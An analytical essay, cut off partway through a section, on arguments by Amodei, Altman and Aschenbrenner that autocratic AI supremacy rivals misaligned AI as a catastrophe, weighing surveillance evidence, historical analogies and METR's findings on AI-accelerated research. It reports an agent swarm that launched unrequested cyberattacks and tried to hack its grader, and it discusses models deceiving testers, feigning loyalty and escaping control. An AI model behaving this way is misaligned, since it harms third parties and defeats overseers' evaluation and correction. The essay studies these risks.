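# Authoritarian AI supremacy as a catastrophic risk in the essays of Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner

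## The authors, their essays and the question they raise

Several leading figures in the AI industry hold that an autocratic government with the most powerful AI would be a catastrophe on the scale of AI escaping human control. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AI "could cause grievous harm to the world" and, in the same sentence, that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too." A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about misaligned AI. An autocratic regime could cause harm even with an AI that obeys perfectly, because the danger comes from the people giving the orders.

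Two other writers, Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, discussed the pairing at greater length. Amodei heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund. The strategy that grew out of these essays is for democracies to build the most powerful AI first, stay ahead of autocracies, and use part of that lead to make the technology safe.

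### The three authors

Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medicine, and was working on its risks by 2016. He has a financial interest in the success of Anthropic, which in November 2026 was aiming for a stock-market listing at about $1.4 trillion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He has acknowledged that his position is awkward, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he lists AI companies among the actors that might use AI to seize power, though he ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party and governments with large datacenters.

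Altman is chief executive and a co-founder of OpenAI, which sells access to its models and needs ever more computing power to do so. In a September 2025 blog post, he called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" (Altman, 2025). This commercial interest is relevant to his political writing. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) summarises four steps he urged on the United States and its allies, including building much more AI infrastructure, from data centers to power plants. In a 2023 essay, Altman pointed to OpenAI's cap on shareholder returns and the nonprofit that governed it as guards against reckless profit-seeking. According to a note that OpenAI added in October 2025, which appears in the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the essay's account of the company's structure is out of date.

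Aschenbrenner has never led an AI lab. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans would follow human intent. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents, according to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of university lecture slides. Two months later he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, and he gave his fund the same name. The fund made large, heavily leveraged bets on memory chips and data centers, which nearly destroyed it in July 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. In November it still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek. The losses did not change his outlook. His investor letter that month predicted "full-on superintelligence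 in 2028", as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. The couple in Roytburg's headline are Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, a personal connection that is relevant when Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree.

These interests do not all favour the same policies. A ban on chip sales to China would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but compulsory testing and a slower pace would burden Anthropic too. Critics answer that a company can shape such rules to suit itself, and Amodei himself mentions accusations of this "regulatory capture". All three men do well, however, if American companies keep building AI, and none of them would profit if the world gave it up. Altman wrote in 2023 that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing was "both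 infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. They may be right, but this is the claim on which readers have most reason to want arguments from people with less at stake.

### The essays

Eleven texts carry the argument, from early 2023 to late 2026.

- **February 2023.** Altman, *Planning for AGI and beyond*: OpenAI's principles for releasing stronger and stronger models step by step, with the sentence that pairs the two dangers.
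- **June 2024.** Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*: 165 pages on why he found human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", with one chapter on controlling superintelligence and another entitled "The Free World Must Prevail".
- **July 2024.** Altman, *Who will control the future of AI?*, in The Washington Post: a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, with "no third option".
- **October 2024.** Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*: mostly about AI's benefits, but also the source of his definition of powerful AI and of the "entente", his proposed coalition of democracies.
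- **January 2025.** Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: a case for keeping advanced chips from China, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a strong and cheap model.
- **February 2025.** Altman, *Three Observations*: the economics of AI, with a warning about authoritarian governments and mass surveillance.
- **June 2025.** Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*: solve alignment first, then spread superintelligence widely.
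- **January 2026.** Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*: five kinds of risk, among them AI that acts against humans and AI that helps someone seize power.
- **June 2026.** Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*: proposals in five areas of policy, including safety tests for AI models on the pattern of aviation regulation.
- **September 2026.** Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it.
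- **November 2026.** Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: an outline of legislation to the same end.

These are essays and opinion pieces, and their authors are forecasting. When *Situational Awareness* came out, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, but one that relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Amodei gave a similar warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Aschenbrenner and Amodei provide most of the detailed reasoning about autocracy. Outside his 2024 op-ed, Altman gives the subject a sentence at most, and in *The Gentle Singularity* he only expresses a wish that superintelligence not be "too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

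### Five terms

Altman and Aschenbrenner usually write of AGI, short for artificial general intelligence. In 2023 Altman defined it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In 2025 he called it "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean systems that solve complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Amodei's term is **powerful AI**, which he defines more precisely. Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to programming. It can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, and it can work on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. The computers that trained it can also run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together on one.

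Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To show the danger, he asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world. The adviser would need to know whether they have hostile aims of their own and, if they simply follow instructions, whose instructions they follow. These two questions correspond to the two halves of Altman's sentence. The number of copies matters as much as the cleverness of each one, because a government that controlled a single such model would have more researchers than any country has ever had.

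**Misalignment** can be mild. Altman's example is the social media feed, whose algorithms are superb at keeping people scrolling, but do so by overriding what they want in the long run. A more alarming case, from 2026, is what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets). A swarm of AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The swarm also tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored its performance.

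Nobody was hurt in that incident, and Amodei says the economic damage was minimal. **Loss of control** is the much worse outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop a misaligned AI. His example is a swarm with the same tendencies and greater abilities. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is based on one incident, and most of its uncertainty is in the step from a contained failure to an unstoppable one. The incident does show that agents can pursue unintended aims together outside a laboratory exercise.

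**Recursive self-improvement** means that AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI. Altman argued that progress would be much faster if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. In June 2025 he thought that the process existed only in a "larval version", with AI tools helping human researchers. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, and that in as little as one to two years, one generation of models might be able to build the next without human help. By September he had concluded that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The process matters to both dangers because developers may find that their models improve faster than anyone can check them, and the first country to start it may gain a growing lead over all others.

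**Export controls** are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. A typical control would bar an American chip designer from selling its best AI processors to a data center in China. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and estimated in January 2026 that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He expects powerful AI to arrive within those years, so he thinks withholding chips could decide who builds it first. Altman's op-ed also called for rules on AI exports, as part of a "commercial diplomacy policy".

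### Two dangers, one trade-off

When Altman wrote his sentence in early 2023, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of working code, as Amodei later recalled. As of December 2026, AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies, have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems well enough to worry banks and governments. In June 2026, Amodei expected powerful AI in the full sense if progress continued for another year or two.

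People inside the companies have begun to act as if the choice were near. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development in case it began to move beyond human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. Amodei's proposals of September and November go further, but he still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

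That condition makes the problem hard. If an American company several months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival discovers that its newest model deceives its testers, it can stop to look for the cause and let the rival gain ground, or press on to protect its lead and perhaps release a system that nobody can control. A worldwide slowdown would also be hard to negotiate, because it would need China's agreement, and Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to deny it the chips it wants.

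Amodei described the dilemma in September 2026 as one that Anthropic had faced since its founding: declining to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Someone who feared only misaligned AI could favour going as slowly as possible, and someone who feared only autocracies, as fast as possible. The essays rule out both answers by treating the two outcomes as comparable disasters. This raises the question of what follows if both dangers are catastrophic and guarding against one makes the other worse.

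## What authoritarian AI supremacy means

Authoritarian AI supremacy is a situation in which an autocratic state has such an advantage in powerful AI that neither its own people nor other states can effectively resist it. An autocratic state is one whose people cannot vote their rulers out or hold them to account in court. This definition is fuller than Altman's 2023 sentence, in which he mentions an autocratic regime with "a decisive superintelligence lead" without explaining what the regime would do with it.

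A regime could become irresistible at home without becoming irresistible abroad, so the fear takes several forms:

- Permanent repression inside one state. Nobody can overthrow the regime from within, but it gains no hold over other countries.
- Conquest or coercion of other states. The regime defeats them, or gets its way because everyone knows that it could.
- A single global dictatorship. One regime controls everybody, and no outside power remains to oppose it.
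- Several autocratic blocs. Rival regimes keep each other in check while each represses its own population.

In Amodei's account, a global dictatorship would combine repression with conquest. He also considers a world of several rival blocs, as in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three totalitarian super-states fight a war that none of them can win. He argues that even if no power could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

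A government needs an advantage over other countries to conquer them or establish a global dictatorship, but to repress its own citizens it needs an advantage only over them, which it could have while trailing the world's leader in AI by a year or more. A regime that cannot be resisted at home but has no such power abroad is not strictly a case of supremacy, though Amodei still wants to prevent it. This matters for policy because democracies could prevent conquest by staying ahead in AI and still leave a billion people under a government they can never remove.

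### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

The fear depends on the argument that rulers need other people's cooperation to keep power. No dictator can personally arrest, censor or shoot a population, so orders pass down through ministers, officers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse, stall, leak or change sides. The ruler must pay, persuade or frighten these people, and find others to watch them, who need watching in turn. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, because the principal, who gives the orders, depends on agents with interests of their own.

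Ordinary people benefit from this dependence. It limits cruelty because, as Amodei writes, humans "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". It also gives large protests their force, since armed men have to decide whether to fire. In August 1991, Communist hardliners seized power in Moscow and prepared to storm the Russian parliament. Members of the special forces refused to lead the assault, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

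Powerful AI could do the agents' work. Software that interprets camera footage could replace informers, a swarm of drones could replace a regiment, and a model that reads every file could replace the officials who keep them. If the AI follows orders, no one is left in the chain of command who could refuse them. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with "principal-agent loyalty problems" as one of three advantages that AI gives autocrats, along with cheaper surveillance and effectiveness against challengers from outside the regime. Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

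Rulers also need their subjects' labour. In his discussion of inequality, Amodei observes that the economy's need for the population as a whole ultimately backs democracy, and that AI could remove this leverage. He is writing about democracies, but a general strike against a dictator would lose its force for the same reason.

The ruler might still depend on people, though the argument assumes otherwise. Someone has to maintain the data centers, write the AI's instructions and hold the passwords, so the ruler may have to fear these engineers instead of the army. But their check on the ruler could become very weak, because a few hundred engineers are much easier to reward and watch than two million soldiers, and AI could take over some of the engineers' work too.

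### Amodei's four tools and Aschenbrenner's robot police

Amodei describes four uses of AI that he thinks favour autocracies, though he grants that some have legitimate uses in defence. One is fully autonomous weapons, which would replace soldiers. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI, with a still more powerful AI coordinating them all. Such a swarm might defeat any army, and at home it could follow every citizen around. The drones in the Russia-Ukraine war are an early sign of this, though he notes that they are not yet fully autonomous.

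AI surveillance would replace informers and censors. Secret police could always record more conversations than they had staff to listen to. A powerful AI could break into almost any computer system, make sense of all the messages it found, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. It could also detect disloyalty forming in a group, so the state could crush it early.

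With AI propaganda, a government would need to coerce fewer people. As evidence, Amodei cites "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop in long conversations with a chatbot. He thinks a much stronger model that learned about someone over years could essentially brainwash "many (most?) people". This is the most speculative of the four tools. Some users have fallen under the influence of chatbots they sought out and trusted, but that is weak evidence that the same would happen to a whole population that knows the government controls the chatbot.

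The last tool is strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany through war and diplomacy. It would work out how best to combine the other three tools and would probably find methods nobody has thought of. It might also correct a persistent weakness of dictatorships, which is that frightened subordinates keep bad news from the leader.

Aschenbrenner had described a similar regime in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The regime has millions of robotic police, AI systems that assess each citizen for dissent, and lie detectors that hardly ever fail. He most emphasizes that the entire army and police could obey one leader, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". Dictatorships have never been permanent, but he thinks superintelligence could make them so by removing nearly everything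 that used to bring them down.

Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. He thinks societies find out by experimenting, competing and correcting their errors, and he fears this outcome because a ruler who could crush all dissent would end that process. Even a well-meaning ruler with superintelligence would therefore be dangerous, and he expects that anyone who had such power would find it hard not to use it.

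### Older theories of lasting tyranny

The idea of permanent tyranny is older than the current AI boom. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, examined it in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), where he distinguished totalitarian governments from ordinary dictatorships by their aims. In the twentieth century, brutal governments in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere killed more than 100 million civilians, though a small fraction of that brutality would have been enough to keep them in power. Caplan argued that the main purpose of the brutality was to turn people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers.

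These regimes did not last long in their extreme form. In *What the Future Holds*, a post on his blog Bet On It that summarizes the chapter, Caplan recalls that Hitler's Reich survived for less than thirteen years and that the Soviet Union and China both became milder after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident. He argues that a totalitarian state outlives its founder only if the next leaders are as committed as the last. But as long as freer countries exist, the state has to expose its future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any political movement toward world government.

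Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. When he quoted this estimate on Econlib in 2008, he warned that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one. He admits that the number is guesswork. His reasoning is more useful, because it implies that some forms of AI-enabled tyranny would be more stable than others. A global dictatorship or a world of autocratic blocs would be more stable than a single repressive state with free neighbors, because a future leader would have no freer country to visit.

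The philosopher Toby Ord counted such outcomes among existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would an unrecoverable dystopia, in which people survive in a terrible world they can never escape. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, draws on his category of the enforced dystopia, which a few people impose on everyone else. Nazi rule was among the worst things that have ever happened, but it doesn't meet Ord's definition because it ended and humanity recovered.

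Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how a regime could achieve such permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets what the founders wanted. A digital record of the founders' goals, with many backups and automatic error correction, could stay unchanged as long as someone maintained the machines. AI systems could apply those goals to new situations, and the institution could check the systems against the original and reset any that had changed. If AI also did the work of government and defence, the institution would need no human successors, which would solve Caplan's problem. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution, once dominant, could pursue almost any goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

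Their argument is about technical feasibility, and it depends on two demanding conditions. Developers must know how to make AI pursue a detailed set of goals faithfully, and the institution must already be safe from rivals. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes one way to meet the second condition. If people settle other star systems, and if defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, then whoever holds one at the start could in principle keep it forever.

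### What AI already does for autocrats

Evidence from existing regimes is on a far smaller scale. The most careful measurements are in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studies facial recognition in China. The paper combines data on 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought AI.

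The economists first tested whether unrest leads security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below a province) rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation reflects how much a quantity usually varies. Some local trend might have caused both increases, so the economists repeated the test using only changes in unrest that the weather helped cause. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but has little to do with police budgets. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

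It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how different prefectures reacted to similar weather. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in weather conducive to unrest was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the figure was about 0.69, a quarter lower. Police AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run places simply have both more AI and less unrest. The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, however, and the true reduction could be close to zero or about twice as large.

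A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest evidence in the data that AI lets a ruler rely on fewer people. The AI companies also benefited. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to begin exporting. Repression in China helped to fund innovation that made repression more effective.

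Other autocracies use similar tools. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that the head of Russia's Investigative Committee has announced that biometric software lets investigators search terabytes of video quickly and has identified hundreds of suspects. Dictatorships also last longer than they used to. Democracy Digest cites an estimate by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then. Digital tools spread over the same period, but much else changed too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI.

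Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) give reasons for doubt in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as surveillance has deepened, though they acknowledge that surveillance may well have prevented other protests. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship and grew into open criticism of the national leadership. People remain angry about unpaid wages and seized land even when censors delete every post about them. The Party also still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, whom AI is supposed to make unnecessary.

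A statistical problem also limits what surveillance can do. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system for predicting dissent needs a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the police punish many harmless people and create new enemies, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of ten million are planning a revolt, and that software classifies 99% of people correctly. It will flag 990 of the plotters, along with about 100,000 people who have done nothing. A better model would make fewer mistakes and could examine each suspect again, so the problem would shrink as AI improved. It would not disappear, because some people who will rebel next year do not yet know that they will.

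These effects are far from lock-in. Existing AI has made unrest somewhat less likely from one quarter to the next, in a state that still employs huge numbers of police. A locked-in regime would have to prevent any successful revolt for generations, with hardly any human help. The Chinese data support the direction of Amodei's argument, particularly the claim that AI can replace some of the state's enforcers. That powerful AI would make lock-in possible is still a forecast, which no study of facial recognition can confirm.

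### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose that a Chinese model took first place on a widely watched benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. China's government would have no more power over other countries than it had the day before, even if commentators announced that China had won the AI race. To gain that power, it would have to run a very large number of copies of the model and put them to military or economic use, and its rivals would have to have no adequate response. A high score is at best evidence of a lead, and anyone who claims that the lead would bring dominance has to argue for that separately.

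Elected governments can also use the four tools at home. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and a predictive policing platform in China. They found the same features making authoritarian practices possible in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to vary significantly between types of regime. Police could access data collected by other agencies, the law failed to deter misuse, and the people meant to oversee the software often did not. Six selected cases cannot show how common such abuses are, but they do show that elections alone do not prevent them.

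An American tracked by licence-plate readers can still sue, complain to a newspaper, and vote against the officials who installed them. As long as those remedies work, the tools may do real harm without amounting to authoritarian supremacy. If an elected leader used the tools to make their own removal impossible, the country would become an autocracy, whatever its constitution said. Amodei takes this possibility seriously and ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of worries, after the Chinese Communist Party.

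An autocracy might also build AI that obeys nobody. If its leaders hurried, skipped the safety tests, and put a misaligned model in charge of their drones and censors, they would lose control along with everyone else. Disloyal agents are an old problem for rulers, but these would be cleverer than the ruler and would hold all the weapons. Authoritarian supremacy therefore requires someone to have solved alignment, at least well enough to keep the AI loyal to the regime. Outsiders might not be able to distinguish it from loss of control at first, because a misaligned model waiting for a chance to act against the regime would also appear loyal.

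### Repression at home and danger abroad

Some critics object that autocracy describes how a state treats its own people and does not make it a threat to anyone else. On this view, other countries should ask whether China is aggressive rather than whether it is autocratic. Many autocracies have left their neighbours alone, and democracies have started wars. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that "the Chinese people themselves" are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression and have no voice in their government's actions. He also thinks that such repression may be the default outcome within China. If he is right, the most likely form of the catastrophe would not directly endanger Americans.

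Aschenbrenner answers with the Party's record. He admits that he does not know its intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad, but says that the history of such dictators "is not pretty". Most of his examples do not answer the objection, though, because they concern people under Chinese rule: the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of freedom in Hong Kong and the censorship of text messages. Only the threats against Taiwan and the ambition for a China-centric world order concern people elsewhere.

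A better reply is that China has about 1.4 billion people, and if their government became impossible to remove, that would be a catastrophe even if no other country were harmed. But this is a humanitarian reason for concern, and it supports different policies from a military one, because an American lead in AI would not in itself free anybody in China.

The argument about dependence also explains why authoritarian rule at home could endanger other countries. Wars have always required soldiers who will fight, taxpayers who will pay and a public that will tolerate the losses, and governments that ran short of these have had to stop fighting. A ruler with a robotic army and an automated economy would need much less of all three, so the technology that protected the regime from its own people would also remove some of the restraints on attacking others. An elected government with the same army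 would also be free of some of these restraints, but it would still have to face voters.

Repression can also spread without conquest. Carrozza and colleagues report that China sells surveillance systems abroad, and that governments interested in such tools range from Myanmar's military junta to elected governments in Indonesia and the Philippines. They think AI may do the most political damage in countries already sliding toward autocracy, because those governments can buy as a package what took China decades to build. But the buyers want these systems, and selling them doesn't give China anything close to the power to command other states.

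This suggests that less would hold China's leaders back if they wanted to conquer anyone, though it doesn't establish that they want to. The military case then depends on whether a lead in AI would give them the means.

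## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both think that a lead in AI could give a country the means to conquer others. Neither of them sets this out as a formal argument, but their reasoning needs four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows.
2. A large lead in AI brings a large lead in weapons, cyber operations and intelligence.
3. Rivals cannot offset that lead, for example with nuclear weapons.
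4. The leader stays in control of its own AI.

If all four claims are true, a country that is slightly ahead when AI begins to build its own successors could end up commanding everyone else. Otherwise, it may become very rich and strong, but others can still resist it. The argument applies to whichever country leads, so it gives both authors reason to fear a Chinese lead and want an American one.

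### The Gulf War and the war with mice

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had about as many troops and as much equipment as the coalition, but the coalition crushed it within days. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's military technology being a few decades more advanced, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of his essay series.

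Losses in the war were extremely uneven. The historian Malkasian (2021) writes that air strikes destroyed a fifth of Iraq's tanks and armored personnel carriers before a ground campaign that lasted only 100 hours. About 240 coalition soldiers died, or one in 3,700, whereas most earlier wars had killed two to five in every hundred. *The Wages of War*, from the Project on Defense Alternatives, estimates that 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi soldiers died. The analyst John Heidenrich, who had interviewed prisoners of war, put the number at only 1,500, according to The Independent. These estimates imply that between 6 and 108 Iraqi soldiers died for each coalition soldier.

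Aschenbrenner applies the example of this war to superintelligence, which he thinks could compress the twentieth century's technological progress into a few years. If "a few" means four, each year would bring 25 years of progress at the twentieth-century rate, and a country one year ahead would have roughly the advantage that the coalition had over Iraq. He concludes that such a lead would be decisive even against states with nuclear weapons.

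The two armies differed in more than technology. *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (The Diplomat, 2018) recounts the military scholar Stephen Biddle's argument that the war really showed "a new ability to exploit mistakes". In Biddle's view, American technology was so devastating because Iraqi soldiers were poorly skilled, and a highly skilled army is largely protected against better weapons. The political scientist John Mueller complains in *The Perfect Enemy* that well-known accounts of the victory hardly mention Iraqi morale. It seems to have been low, since the coalition captured 71,000 Iraqis, of whom only about 2,000 were wounded, according to The Independent.

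The Gulf War shows what a technological lead of a few decades can do against a badly trained and demoralised army. China and the United States have much better armies than Iraq had. Aschenbrenner could answer that powerful AI would create a gap in skill as well, because it would plan the operations and fly the drones.

Victory in the Gulf War did not bring lasting dominance. The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The United States also had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but found it easier to destroy enemy units than to control a hostile population. AI surveillance and robotic police might make an occupation easier, but the Gulf War provides no evidence about that.

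Amodei uses a more extreme comparison, a war between humans and mice. If one country's military owned the whole "country of geniuses" and other countries had nothing equivalent, he writes, those countries "would be outsmarted at every turn". Mice cannot catch up with humans, steal their plans or threaten to destroy their cities. But a rival a few months behind would have millions of somewhat less capable AI geniuses of its own. The comparison would fit only if a lead of months first grew into something like the difference between two species.

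### Whether faster research makes a lead grow

Amodei thinks that recursive self-improvement could make this happen, giving the leader what he calls a "runaway advantage".

The best measurements of whether AI speeds up AI research come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased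 models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement with an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

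Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it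 plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that part of its lead is knowledge competitors could use if they obtained it. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks that China could gain as much from stealing the best American algorithms as from multiplying its computing power by 10 to 100, and that stealing the file containing a finished AGI model would let it catch up at once.

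Even without theft, faster progress does not by itself make a lead longer. Suppose two developers each gain 10 points a year on some scale of capability, and the leader is 5 points, or six months, ahead. At 100 points, a developer's AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. The leader gets there first, and has 110 points when the follower reaches 100 six months later. From then on both gain 20 points a year, and the leader stays 10 points ahead. The gap in capability has doubled, but the lead is still six months.

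METR's result therefore supports Aschenbrenner's argument more than Amodei's. Aschenbrenner's argument requires only very fast progress, because a constant one-year lead could then amount to decades of technological progress. Amodei's runaway advantage requires the follower to go through the same stages more slowly than the leader did, perhaps because it has fewer chips. METR's assessment of one company cannot show whether that is happening. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This might mean that Anthropic is widening its lead over the others, but METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

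A constant lead also disappears if progress stops. If AI in the example reached a ceiling at 200 points, the follower would get there six months after the leader and the gap would close. To turn a temporary gap into lasting dominance, the leader would have to disarm its rivals or shut down their AI programmes while it was still ahead.

Progress could slow because research requires judgement, which AI companies find harder to train than coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI did nine tenths of a researcher's work instantly but humans still had to do the rest, research would be at most ten times faster.

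Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection and thought the last tenth of the work might delay full automation by a year or two. He also conceded that a shortage of computing power would hold back a huge number of automated researchers. But he thought it would be surprising if 100,000 times as much research labour did not speed up progress at least tenfold. That seems reasonable, although no one has been able to test it.

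### From better models to better weapons

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, replied in *The Race to What?* (2026) that this leaves out most of the steps between a lead and military dominance. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that a claim about a lead has to specify what the lead is in.

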